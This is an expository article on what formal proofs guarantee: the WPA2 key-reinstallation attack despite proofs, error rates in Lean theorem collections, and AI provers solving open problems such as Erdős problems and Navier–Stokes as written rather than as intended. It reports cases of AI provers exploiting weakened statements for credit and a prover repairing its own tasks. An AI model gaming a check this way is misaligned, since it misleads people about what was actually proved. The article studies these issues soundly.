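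In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens showed that an attacker within radio range could often decrypt WPA2 traffic anyway, without learning the password or the key. WPA2 numbers each encrypted packet, and its encryption is safe only if no number is used twice with the same key. When a device installs a key, it starts encrypting with that key and resets the numbering. If the access point doesn't receive the device's confirmation, it resends the message that prompts the installation, so the device installs the same key again and starts reusing numbers. An attacker can cause this by blocking the confirmation.

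The property researchers had proved about the handshake was still true, since the key stayed secret. Other proofs had shown that the encryption was secure as long as no number was repeated. According to Matthew Green's blog post *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the problem was in the connection between the handshake and the encryption, which apparently nobody had examined closely. The encryption proof needed a guarantee that a device would install each key only once, which the handshake proof didn't provide.

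The encryption proofs already included the condition that numbers never repeat. According to its abstract, the handshake proof holds under a variety of strategies for recovering from failures, but the abstract doesn't mention the installation of keys. A reader could have found the gap by asking which theorem guaranteed the encryption's condition, but nothing in either theorem indicated the gap.

Repairing the protocol was harder than finding the flaw. The standards body adopted a countermeasure, but a year later Vanhoef and Piessens (2018), in *Release the Kraken*, bypassed it by combining ordinary handshake messages with messages meant for devices waking from a power-saving mode. They concluded that a formal model of the standard would help.

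Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, built the first model of WPA2 detailed enough to show the known attacks. It covers the handshake, the encryption, the power-saving mode and the interactions between them. It also lets the attacker exploit the reuse of numbers meant to be used only once, whereas such models traditionally treat encryption as perfect. The model allowed the known attacks when countermeasures were left out. Cremers and colleagues then proved that, with a suitable set of countermeasures, the keys stay secret and the handshake authenticates both sides. Testing the model without countermeasures is like mutation testing, since the proof for the repaired protocol would be worthless if the broken protocol had also come out as secure.

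Their theorem covers the protocol's design, so a device can still implement it incorrectly. In the 2017 attack, some Linux and Android devices responded to the repeated message by replacing the real key with an all-zero key, which made the attack much worse.

### Do the proofs mislead?

seL4's own overview says that the kernel prevents programs from learning each other's information without authorization. Critics can point out that this sentence doesn't mention timing, and that a reader has to open another page to learn that the developers know of channels the proof doesn't cover. Some of the doubts come from inside the field. Murray, who has worked on seL4's timing proofs, and van Oorschot ask what proofs about software deliver to its users, and with what side effects, in "Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects" (*BP*, 2018).

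seL4's developers reply that assumptions aren't defects in a proof. A complete list replaces the job of checking many thousands of lines of code with that of checking a few specific things. Their own record supports this. They report no functional correctness defects in about 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009, and small defects in every class of code that the proof left out, including the startup code and the code that relies on assumptions about hardware. Researchers also developed time protection specifically to close the timing gap that the confidentiality proof had left open.

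But the usefulness of a list depends on how specific its entries are. An engineer who reads "The startup code is correct" knows what to inspect. "The model includes every relevant channel" covers Spectre, Hertzbleed and any attack discovered later, so it correctly limits the theorem but gives little idea where to look. A list also can't include an assumption that its writers didn't notice they were making, such as the missing interrupt clause. The developers acknowledge a similar risk in their treatment of the kernel's own use of virtual memory. They write that readers have to trust them to have identified all the necessary conditions, because the proof doesn't force them to do so.

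The critics are therefore right about short summaries such as "proved secure", but not about the theorems, which apply only to what their definitions cover. The proofs also didn't create most of these leaks, since an unverified kernel on the same processor has the same timing channels. The Wi-Fi proof is the most likely to have done harm, because researchers regarded the handshake as secure for twelve years and may have examined it less closely as a result. Nobody has shown that they did, and the standard's complexity and restricted availability, which Green also blames, would have discouraged close study anyway.

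## Error rates in collections of formalized theorems

A theorem about whole numbers has no running time or power use that a formal model could omit, so once Lean accepts a proof, the main remaining risk is that the formal statement is wrong. Researchers test AI provers on large collections of formal statements, and several teams have compared these statements with their sources. Most statements are added without a formal proof, so a mistake that a proof attempt would have exposed can go unnoticed for years.

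### Six kinds of misformalization

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public repository, started at Google DeepMind, of 7,559 Lean statements. Of these, 1,642 are open problems and 2,923 are research results that already have a proof on paper. The other 2,994 are supporting statements, mostly small tests of the definitions.

The maintainers sort misformalizations into three levels by where the error arose. At the translation level, the source was accurate and explicit, but whoever wrote the Lean version made a mistake. At the underspecified level, the source was accurate, but something was left unstated. At the source level, the source didn't match its author's intent. The maintainers distinguish six types within these levels and have fixed 291 cases.

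| Level | Type | Fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 (3%) | A misplaced bracket changes how Lean groups a formula |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 (35%) | The writer forgets that Lean's natural numbers include 0 |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 (48%) | The Lean version omits a hypothesis that the source states |
| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | 23 (8%) | The source means "for all large enough *N*" but leaves this out |
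| Source | Reporting | 15 (5%) | A later paper repeats a problem without the words "at most" |
| Source | Mathematical | 1 (under 1%) | The source omits a bound, which makes the problem trivial |

One of the semantic errors was in this definition of a polynomial whose coefficients are all odd:

```
def Polynomial.HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

The second line requires the coefficient of *xⁱ* to be odd for every natural number *i*. But Lean gives a polynomial a coefficient for every power of *x*, and those above its degree are 0, which is even. For example, 1 + *x* + *x*² fails at *i* = 3. No polynomial meets the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials would be vacuously true. The corrected line begins `∀ i ≤ f.natDegree`, which limits the requirement to coefficients up to the degree.

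The Lean version of Erdős Problem 944 contained a misrepresentation error. The problem is whether, for every *k* ≥ 4 and *r* ≥ 1, there is a graph that needs *k* colors and meets certain other conditions. The Lean version fixed the set of vertices before *k* and *r*, so the same set had to work for all their values. No finite set can, since a graph on 1,000 vertices never needs 1,001 colors. The correction lets the set of vertices depend on *k* and *r*.

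### One repository, several error rates

The repository's 291 fixes and 7,559 statements give a ratio of about 4%, but the fixes cover only errors that somebody noticed, and the statements include thousands of small tests. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) counts 511 fixes and 3,604 statements in the same repository, or 14%. The two papers probably differ in what they count as a statement and as a fix. Neither ratio estimates how many statements are wrong today, because the maintainers have already corrected those errors and a statement can need more than one correction.

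A better estimate comes from an audit of 100 statements that the maintainers had drawn at random from those that aren't open problems and frozen as a test set for provers. They found 14 unfaithful, which they treat as a lower bound. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 22%. The sample includes 43 tests and library facts. Nearly all statements of these two kinds in the repository have proofs, so mistakes in them are less likely to survive. The rate for research problems is therefore probably higher, and would be 28% if all 14 errors were among the sample's 50 research results.

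The 14 errors affect a prover's score in different ways. Seven slightly change the meaning but leave a valid problem at least as hard as the original. Four make the statement unprovable. Three weaken the claim, and at most two of those have a trivial shortcut.

Claude Opus 5, with access to Lean, proved 68 of the 100 statements. At most three of the proofs (about 4%) exploited a weakened statement, so the score is a fair measure of the model's skill. But up to ten of the proofs (about 15%) may prove something other than what the source claims, which would matter to a mathematician who wanted to cite the result.

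### Provers as auditors

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, regularly tries to prove and disprove statements across the Formal Conjectures repository, and people inspect what it solves. According to *Formal Conjectures*, these inspections mainly reveal misformalizations. A surprising solution is therefore a good reason to reread the statement, though it becomes a weaker one as provers get better at solving real problems.

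Testing definitions can catch some mistakes earlier. For example, a group has polynomial growth if there are constants *C* and *d* such that, for every *n* ≥ 1, the number of elements that can be written with at most *n* generators is at most *C* × *nᵈ*. The repository's first version of this definition also applied the bound at *n* = 0. The number of elements there is 1, while the bound is 0 unless *d* = 0, so only finite groups qualified. Trying to prove that the integers have polynomial growth would have exposed the error.

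Formalization can also improve the source, as it did for Erdős Problem 978. The problem concerns an irreducible polynomial *f* of degree *k* with integer coefficients, and asked whether *f*(*n*) is (*k* − 2)-power-free for infinitely many *n*. A number is *m*-power-free if it isn't divisible by the *m*th power of any prime. Consider

*f*(*n*) = *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)(*n* + 3)(*n* + 4) + 8,

which has degree 5. Five consecutive whole numbers include at least two even ones, one of which is a multiple of 4, so their product is divisible by 8. Every value of *f* is therefore divisible by 2³, and none is 3-power-free. The literal answer is no, for a reason that has little to do with what Erdős was asking.

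After several attempts at formalization, the problem's wording changed. It now assumes that *k* is greater than 3 and not a power of two, and that for every prime *p*, some value of *f* isn't divisible by *p* to the power *k* − 2. The last condition rules out the example above.

A prover can expose a mistake only if it can prove or disprove the faulty statement. AI systems that also read the source can find more mistakes. Browning and colleagues spent ten months writing Lean versions of the main theorems of 50 papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and reviewed each one in depth. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol compare the statements with the papers and look for disproofs. The models found mistakes in 11 of the Lean versions. In another seven cases, the paper's own theorem was false as printed because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. One of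 these theorems bounds a positive number by a multiple of log ℓ, which fails when ℓ = 1 because log 1 = 0.

After specialists had written and reviewed the 50 statements, 36% still needed changes. This is surprising because the team had started with the theorems that were easiest to state. Mathlib already had every definition needed for 36 of the 50, so deep chains of new definitions can't be the only cause of errors. No one has found another mistake since the release, and outside teams had proved 40 of the corrected statements by October 2026.

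*h1* (2026) reports a mistake in the repository's version of a much more famous problem, the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The formal statement omitted the Hausdorff condition, which requires any two distinct points to have neighborhoods that don't overlap. Mathematicians usually include this condition in the definition of a manifold, so they don't repeat it. Without it, some non-Hausdorff spaces are counterexamples to the statement, and a contributor to the repository proved this in Lean.

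*OpenFrontiers* (2026) had two AI reviewers check each of its 200 Lean statements. One compared the statement with its source clause by clause, and the other looked for an easy proof or refutation. Twenty-two statements needed repairs. After the repairs, the reviewers found no serious faults but noted minor problems in 61 statements. Any mistakes that both reviewers missed would not appear in these results.

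AI reviewers can also raise many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems, many with known errors. It caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

### Competition problems and textbook exercises

Auditors have also examined older collections. miniF2F has 488 problems, mostly from school competitions and olympiads; ProofNet has 371 undergraduate exercises; and PutnamBench has 672 problems from the Putnam, an American university competition. The table lists mistakes of any kind separately from those known to make a statement false or unprovable.

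| Collection | Statements with a mistake | Known to be false or unprovable |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | About 40% of 488 | 16 (3%) |
| ProofNet | 118 of 371 (32%) | At least 5 (1%) |
| PutnamBench | At least 28 of 672 (4%) | At least 15 (2%) |
| *Annals* theorems | 18 of 50 (36%) | At least 7 (14%) |
| *Formal Conjectures* sample | 14 of 100 | 4 |

The figures for miniF2F come from *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), for which Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh checked every problem by hand and corrected more than 300 Lean statements. One of the 16 unprovable problems assumes that *r*^(1/3) + 1/*r*^(1/3) = 3 and asks for a proof that *r*³ + 1/*r*³ = 5778. In school mathematics, the cube root of −8 is −2, but Mathlib's general power function gives (−8)^(1/3) = 1 because it takes the real part of a complex root. With that definition, some negative values of *r* also meet the assumption, and for those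 values *r*³ + 1/*r*³ is negative.

The corrected collection may still contain faults. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on two corrected versions and reported eight certified faults in each, including three counterexamples. Ospanov and colleagues say they supply a formal proof for every problem, which conflicts with these findings unless the two teams examined different releases.

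Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, found 118 mistakes in ProofNet and released a corrected version. The automatic checkers could certify only five faults in the original, each with a counterexample. Most mistakes evidently leave the statement true, or make it false in a way that a simple search can't detect.

Human auditors make mistakes too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticize a ProofNet exercise for omitting an assumption they say the theorem needs, that the vector space is finite-dimensional. The exercise takes a linear map and asks for a subspace that shares only the zero vector with the map's null space but has the same image as the whole space. Given the axiom of choice, one of Lean's standard axioms, such a subspace also exists in infinite dimensions. The Lean version is therefore true, and more general than the textbook's.

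PutnamBench's low error rates probably reflect how people looked for errors rather than better statements. The figures come from Logical Intelligence, which was trying to solve the problems with its prover, Aleph. The company first reported counterexamples to 15 statements, which the PutnamBench team checked. Its *Aleph prover* (2026) describes a later run in which Aleph solved all 672 problems after fixing errors in 28. A prover that repairs its own task could also make the task easier, so somebody else has to check the repairs.

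Readers found other errors in PutnamBench as soon as it came out. In a July 2024 discussion in the Lean community, David Renshaw pointed out that one problem supplied a condition as the default value of a parameter. Lean allows other values to replace a default, so the theorem would have to hold for all of those too. Adam Topaz looked through a few more problems and found the same mistake in another.

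### Conjectures about integer sequences

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested language models on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. An AI agent had translated the conjectures into Lean for an earlier project. Adamczewski argues that they carry a relatively low risk of misformalization because they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations rather than objects that depend on long chains of definitions. The encyclopedia also lists the first terms of each sequence, so anyone can check whether the Lean definition produces them.

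The earlier project's system resolved 44 of the conjectures, and human reviewers found no misformalizations among them. With only 44 cases, the true misformalization rate among solved conjectures could still be as high as 7%. Adamczewski used the statements without further checks and thinks at least some are probably wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the conjectures, but a second checker rejected its submissions for five conjectures whose Lean versions had an unusual defect.

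Formal statements that use only simple definitions can also be wrong because of Lean's conventions for natural numbers, such as 2 − 3 = 0. These conventions are a typical cause of the semantic errors in *Formal Conjectures*, and they can easily introduce errors when a conjecture about integer sequences is formalized.

### Easier, harder and impossible tasks

A formal statement gets easier if it omits part of what the solver should prove or adds a helpful assumption. In Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad, solvers must prove an inequality and determine when equality holds, but miniF2F's version left out the second part. Omitting a helpful assumption usually makes a statement harder to prove, and omitting a necessary one makes it false. A false statement is impossible to solve unless the test also accepts disproofs, as *OEIS Open* does.

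Formalization errors can lower provers' scores by making statements unprovable, or raise them by making statements easier to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues repaired 20 unprovable statements from four collections. Two provers that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the repaired versions, respectively. Repairing ProofNet's weakened statements lowered the scores of the provers they tested. In a collection with both kinds of error, the effects partly cancel, so a plausible total score is not evidence that the statements are correct.

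Errors can also favor one prover over another. In a May 2025 Lean community discussion, Thomas Zhu described a wrong statement in miniF2F that DeepSeek's prover had apparently solved by exploiting the mistake. Kimina, a competing prover, had not solved it. The error therefore raised DeepSeek's score and may have lowered Kimina's.

Ospanov and colleagues' results suggest that weakened statements help weak provers most. They classified 45 problems in miniF2F's test half as excessively simplified. After they restored the full difficulty, the number solved by DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 fell from 21 to 10, while the number solved by Goedel-Prover-V2, the strongest prover they tested, fell from 42 to 36. They also repaired 13 unprovable problems, of which Goedel-Prover-V2 then solved eight and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 solved four. Across the whole test half, though, the gap between the two provers only grew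 from 32 to 33 percentage points.

Ospanov and colleagues also measured end-to-end accuracy. A translation model turned each English problem into Lean, a prover tried to prove the result, and people compared the proved theorem with the original competition problem. With the best pair of systems on the uncorrected test half, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the problems, but the figure fell to 49.2% when oversimplified versions got no credit. (The paper's abstract gives lower starting figures, of about 36% and 40%.) On the corrected collection, Lean accepted proofs for 74.2% of the problems, and 69.7% earned credit under the stricter rule.

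## Open problems that AI solved as written but not always as intended

A mistake in a competition problem distorts a prover's score, but people already know the mathematics. With an open problem, they want the result itself and have no known answer to compare it with. A literal solution, which fits the problem as written but not as intended, can therefore be mistaken for a breakthrough until someone rereads the problem statement.

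Most of the evidence comes from the hundreds of open problems that Paul Erdős scattered through his papers and talks. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, has collected them on a website since 2023.

### Seven hundred problems and thirteen answers

Failures usually go unreported, so announced successes don't show how often AI solves the wrong problem. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) reported both successes and failures in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and its built-in verifier, also a language model, passed 212 of them as possibly correct. Mathematicians set aside 12 as ambiguous and graded the other 200.

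| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but only under an unintended reading | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and as intended | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 correct proofs, 50 (79%) were literal solutions. That is worse than the earlier hypothetical example, in which 68% of the successes of a solver good at finding loopholes were spurious. Of the 13 intended answers, eight had already been published. The other five were apparently new, but three solved only part of a problem.

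The 79% overstates how many of the problems were badly written. Some of the 50 resulted from a slip on the website or in Erdős's own papers, but more often Aletheia misread a technical term because it hadn't been given the definitions on Bloom's site. "Convolution", for example, can mean combining the values of two functions at pairs of numbers with a given sum or with a given product. A mathematician who opened the site would have known which one to use.

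Erdős left a condition out of Erdős Problem 75 when he stated it in a 1995 paper, and the website copied his version accurately. The problem asks for an infinite graph that needs exactly ℵ₁ colors, the smallest uncountable number, if connected points must have different colors. Every large finite piece of the graph must also contain many points with no connections between them. Aletheia used a theorem published in 2020 to prove correctly that such a graph exists. Outside experts then pointed out that the graph was also supposed to have only ℵ₁ points. Without that limit, a solver can use a much larger graph.

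### Which gap a Lean proof closes

*LeanMarathon* (2026), in which AI agents formalized two papers on Erdős problems, describes a gap that a complete Lean proof closes. Lean proofs would close only some of the gaps in Aletheia's answers. If Aletheia had been required to prove its results in Lean, the checker would have rejected the 137 flawed arguments. It would still have accepted the 50 solutions that solved the problems only as written, along with the 13 that solved them as intended, provided the Lean statements used the same readings of the problems.

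Feng and colleagues conclude that formal verification can't help with misread problems. That is true of checking a proof, but writing the formal statement can help. A Lean statement has to specify which kind of convolution it uses, so the solver can't confuse the two. The person writing the statement can still choose the wrong kind, but is less likely to after reading the site's definitions. Misunderstood conventions were the most common cause of the 50 errors, so formalizing the 700 problems first might have prevented many of them. It wouldn't have helped with Problem 75, where a faithful translation would have preserved Erdős's omission.

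Lean also has a drawback here, because only a tiny part of the research literature exists in it. A solver that has to work in Lean can't simply cite a theorem from 2020.

### Nine statements and three meanings of "density"

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus started from Lean statements. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports that it attempted all 353 statements of Erdős problems then in the Formal Conjectures repository and resolved nine, or 2.5%. The nine statements come from seven problems.

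| Problem | What AlphaProof Nexus settled |
|---|---|
| 26, 125, 152 and 846 | The problem, without ambiguity |
| 741 | Two of three readings of its first part |
| 12 | Two of its three parts |
| 138 | A variant, which Erdős had also posed |

The results on the last three problems partially answer real questions, which is much better than solving a problem nobody meant to pose. But seven problems are too few to give a reliable rate, and the comparison with Aletheia favors Lean because the maintainers had already corrected many of the statements in the repository.

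In Problem 741, *A* is a set of whole numbers, and the set of all sums of two members of *A* has positive density. The question is whether *A* can always be divided into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density.

The density of a set is the share of the numbers up to *N* that belong to it, as *N* grows. This share doesn't always approach a single value. For the numbers whose first digit is 1, it keeps swinging between about 11% and 56%, so the set has a lower density of 1/9 and an upper density of 5/9, but no exact density. AlphaProof Nexus showed that the answer to Problem 741 is no if "density" means exact density and yes if it means upper density. The question remains open for lower density. Bloom's site now marks the problem as solved.

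Whoever formalized the question in Lean had to notice that it had three versions, which a reader of the English could easily miss. The formalization couldn't show which version Erdős had in mind, or whether he had thought about the difference.

### An easy version of Problem 124

In November 2025, Aristotle, a prover made by the company Harmonic, solved Erdős Problem 124 in Lean without human help. The problem starts with several different bases *d*, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1, such as 3, 4 and 7 (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1). The question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power at most once.

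There is a short proof if the powers include *d*⁰ = 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the powers in increasing order are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. Sums of these powers give every whole number as long as no power exceeds the total of all the earlier ones by more than 1. If the next power is *M*, the powers of each base *d* below *M* add up to at least (*M* − 1)/(*d* − 1). Adding this over all the bases gives at least *M* − 1, so *M* exceeds the total of the earlier powers by at most 1.

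The version in the original 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li leaves out the 1s and can also leave out more of the small powers. The short proof fails for this version, which is much harder.

Bloom explained the difference in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a Lean community discussion started by Nguyễn (2025). Erdős had asked the easier question by himself in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997. Bloom thought Erdős might have meant the harder one and written it down wrongly, but called this pure speculation. The 1996 paper doesn't mention the short argument, which suggests that its four writers may have missed it, in which case Aristotle solved what Erdős asked.

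The Lean statement also had a hypothesis that the theorem didn't need. A proof that relied on it would have covered fewer cases than the English question. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has promoted Lean for years, had warned early in the discussion that something seemed wrong with the formal statement and that someone should check it "before everyone goes crazy".

### Agreeing on the question first

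Problem 728 is to find infinitely many whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* such that *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)!. Both *a* and *b* must be at least a fixed fraction of *n*, and their sum must exceed *n* by more than a given multiple of log *n*. Taking *a* = *n* trivially solves the problem as written, because both products then equal *n*!*b*!.

Participants on Bloom's site had to agree on what Erdős had meant before anyone could claim a solution. They understood him to want *a* and *b* to be well below *n*. Aristotle and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro then solved that version. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls even this version minor and says that known methods were enough to solve it.

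Adamczewski and Bloom did this work in advance for a test of AI provers. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that would each deserve a paper in a leading journal if a person solved them. When a problem could mean several things, he picked the version closest to its "spirit", which was usually the hardest. He also reviewed the 18 machine-translated statements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 under the test's rules and five in all after further attempts, at a total cost of more than $220,000. One of the five was Erdős's first serious problem, a 1931 conjecture that the model disproved.

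Adamczewski and Bloom treat all five results as real answers to the problems. This is encouraging, but most of the 68 problems are well known, so many mathematicians had already read their wording closely. An expert choosing among obscure problems would have less of this earlier scrutiny to rely on.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The most famous literal solution, if it is one, concerns the motion of fluids. The Navier–Stokes equations relate a fluid's velocity *u* to its pressure *p*:

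∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = *ν*Δ*u* − ∇*p* + *f*.

Here *ν* measures the fluid's viscosity, or internal friction, and *f* is an external force such as gravity. A second equation is the condition that the fluid can't be compressed. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could determine whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official problem statement, which lists four alternatives to prove.

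| Alternative | Space | External force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unbounded | None | Every smooth flow stays smooth |
| B | Periodic, the same pattern repeating in every direction | None | Every smooth flow stays smooth |
| C | Unbounded | Any smooth force, within limits | Some flow breaks down |
| D | Periodic | Any smooth force, within limits | Some flow breaks down |

A proof of C satisfies the official statement but leaves A undecided, because every flow without a force might stay smooth even if some designed force could make a flow break down.

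On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced proofs of C and D by an unreleased model. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force drives it into a shrinking, ever faster vortex. A group of around 10,000 agents working at the same time found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

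A force helps because someone can invent a flow that breaks down, put it into the equation and define *f* as whatever makes the two sides equal. If any force were allowed, this would solve the problem at once. But the official statement requires *f* to be smooth, even at the moment when the velocity becomes infinite, so the enormous terms in the equation have to cancel almost perfectly. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing this approach and had achieved breakdowns in related equations, but with rough forces.

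According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, most specialists usually write the problem without the force because they assumed it made no difference to whether a flow breaks down. They also wanted to know whether a flow can break down through the fluid's own motion, and a breakdown that depends on a specially designed force doesn't settle that question.

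Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, says that the model found and exploited a loophole. But according to OpenAI, its staff suggested alternatives A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, so the agents that succeeded didn't have to discover the easier route themselves. The case is good evidence that an official problem can have an alternative that experts don't care about, but weak evidence that solvers look for one.

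### What the experts said

Fefferman was "thrilled that the problem was solved", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, and called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago said that the Clay problem was settled but "the main problem for the Navier-Stokes equations is not". Córdoba defended the use of a force, pointing out that every known fluid is subject to one.

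Within ten days, three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method can't be extended to the version of the problem that has no force. If the force is removed, the breakdown disappears. According to Howlett, Silvestre thinks this essentially proves that the official version is a different problem from the one specialists wanted to solve.

Experts disagree about whether alternative C was ever the real question, although it had been in the official statement for 26 years. The Lean translation did not cause this dispute, which would be the same if the proof were on paper.

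A reported solution to the intended problem followed soon after. On November 20, Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had proved, with heavy use of AI, that a flow can break down without any force. They also had a Lean version. They first computed an approximate solution and then proved that an exact one lies nearby, which is one of the routes that specialists expected. Tao considers the general strategy clear but says that the paper needs more work before it is a properly written proof.

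The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't awarded a prize for either result. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published in September, said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that the evaluation would be deliberately unhurried. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on December 4, is mostly about the Riemann hypothesis, but says that the institute is still following how mathematicians come to understand the Navier–Stokes results. Neither announcement discusses the force. The prize rules require publication and at least two years of scrutiny (TVP World, *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*), and the institute has sole authority to interpret them (Clay Mathematics Institute, *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, 2018). OpenAI has said that it doesn't intend to claim the money.

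In 2011, Tao noticed another loophole in the official statement, besides the force. The periodic version required the velocity to repeat from cell to cell but not the pressure. A pressure that falls steadily across space can accelerate the entire fluid in one direction while the velocity still repeats. Specialists would normally exclude such solutions. Allowing them makes no real difference to B, because without a force, someone moving along with the accelerating fluid would see an ordinary solution. But it makes D harder, because the force there doesn't move with the fluid. The extra solutions are therefore different from ordinary ones, and a proof has to rule all of them out. A solver looking for easy answers won't reveal a loophole like this, which makes the problem harder than its author intended.

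### Solving the problem as written

One policy is to have AI systems solve the formal statement exactly as written and leave repairs to people. The best reason for this is predictability. Anyone can read the Lean statement and know which problem the solver will attempt, and the checker will reject a proof of anything else. The solver also doesn't need information about who Erdős was or what mathematicians find interesting, which matters if people have deliberately withheld it.

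A literal solution can also show people where a problem statement is wrong, as the trivial solution to Problem 728 made the missing condition obvious. The problem may still be solved once its statement is fixed. *h1* reports that a prover settled two conjectures about graphs after their statements had been corrected. Sometimes the literal question is the right one, as it may have been with Problem 124, and a solver that assumed Erdős had made a mistake would have skipped it.

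The main burden is on experts' time. Feng and colleagues spent longer working out whether the correct solutions answered the intended problems, and whether anyone had published them before, than on any other step. They had to examine almost five correct proofs for each one that answered the intended problem. They needed outside specialists to assess the solution to Problem 75, because the proof wasn't trivial and the statement matched its source. A corrected statement can also be wrong, and the solver may then find another loophole in it.

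The policy works reasonably well in mathematics because a literal solution does little damage while people read it. It would be much riskier where people act on an answer before checking what it means.

### Solving the problem as intended

The other policy is charitable interpretation, in which the solver works out what the author most plausibly meant and solves that. Mathematicians do this routinely. Nobody who read Problem 728 thought that Erdős wanted *a* = *n*, and a referee would reject that solution. Even a little more context would have helped Aletheia, since most of its errors involved terms that the website defines.

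Some of the knowledge this takes is purely mathematical. Without knowing anything else about Erdős, a solver can recognize that *a* = *n* makes a problem trivial and that a problem on a list of open questions probably isn't supposed to be trivial. Bloom's preference for the hardest version would be a simple rule, but it would have made the solver ignore the easier question in Problem 124, and Bloom himself didn't always follow it.

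Other cases require knowledge of people. To decide whether the Navier–Stokes problem includes a force, a solver would have to know what specialists in fluid mechanics care about, and they disagree. The problem's official author was happy with the forced solution, but Silvestre wasn't. To guess well, a solver needs a detailed model of what people want, which some proposals for safe AI try to avoid giving it.

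Charitable interpretation also makes the task less predictable. Two systems given the same statement may solve different problems, in which case their results aren't comparable. The checker can confirm that a proof fits the solver's revised statement, but not that the revision was justified. A solver that gets credit for solving problems has an incentive to choose a reading it can solve. Someone would then have to review the solver's interpretation as well as the original statement, which removes much of the benefit of a formal task.

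### Reporting that a problem looks too easy

A solver could instead answer the literal question and warn people when the answer came suspiciously easily. In Nguyễn's thread, Joseph Myers made a similar proposal to run AI systems on the whole Formal Conjectures repository and report their successes, failures and every statement they found to be misformalized. The solver wouldn't have to guess what anyone meant, and the statement would stay fixed until a person changed it.

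An easy solution doesn't by itself show that a problem was misstated, though. The statement of Problem 397 was fine, but the problem had a simple counterexample, which Aletheia and other AI systems found. The problem turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team.

| Problem | Did it look too easy? | Was the reading unintended? |
|---|---|---|
| 728, with *a* = *n* | Yes | Yes |
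| 124, with the 1s | Yes | Possibly |
| 397 | Yes | No |
| 75 | Not obviously | Yes |
| Navier–Stokes, alternative C | No | Experts disagree |

A warning about unexpectedly easy solutions would have caught the trivial answer to Problem 728 and prompted a reasonable question about Problem 124. It would have been a false alarm for Problem 397, and Feng and colleagues found that many open Erdős problems are easy and had stayed open only because nobody had tried them. It would not have flagged Navier–Stokes, because the agents in the OpenAI project produced about 130 billion tokens to solve it.

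A solver would be more useful if it reported what its solution depends on. After solving a problem, it could tighten the conditions one at a time and record which of the stricter versions it can still prove. For Problem 728, it would report that the proof fails if *a* must be smaller than *n*. For Navier–Stokes, it would report that the proof needs a force and leaves statements A and B open. For Problem 741, it would give a separate answer for each kind of density, as AlphaProof Nexus did for two of the three.

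None of this requires knowledge of people, and a checker can confirm each version that the solver claims to have proved. But the solver must choose the right conditions to vary. It might well not have tried limiting the number of points in the graph for Problem 75, because nothing in the statement suggests that their number matters. The extra attempts also take computing time, and the stricter versions may be as hard as any open problem. Still, an expert could then start from a list of what the solution does and doesn't cover, instead of finding the weak point in a correct proof.

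## How experts review the statements and definitions of large formal proofs

After a checker accepts a proof, a reviewer still has to read the final statement, every definition it depends on and the list of axioms the proof uses. This material can be much shorter than the proof. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude, that fills 175,187 files. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, two of those files contain the whole claim and the rest are only used to prove it.

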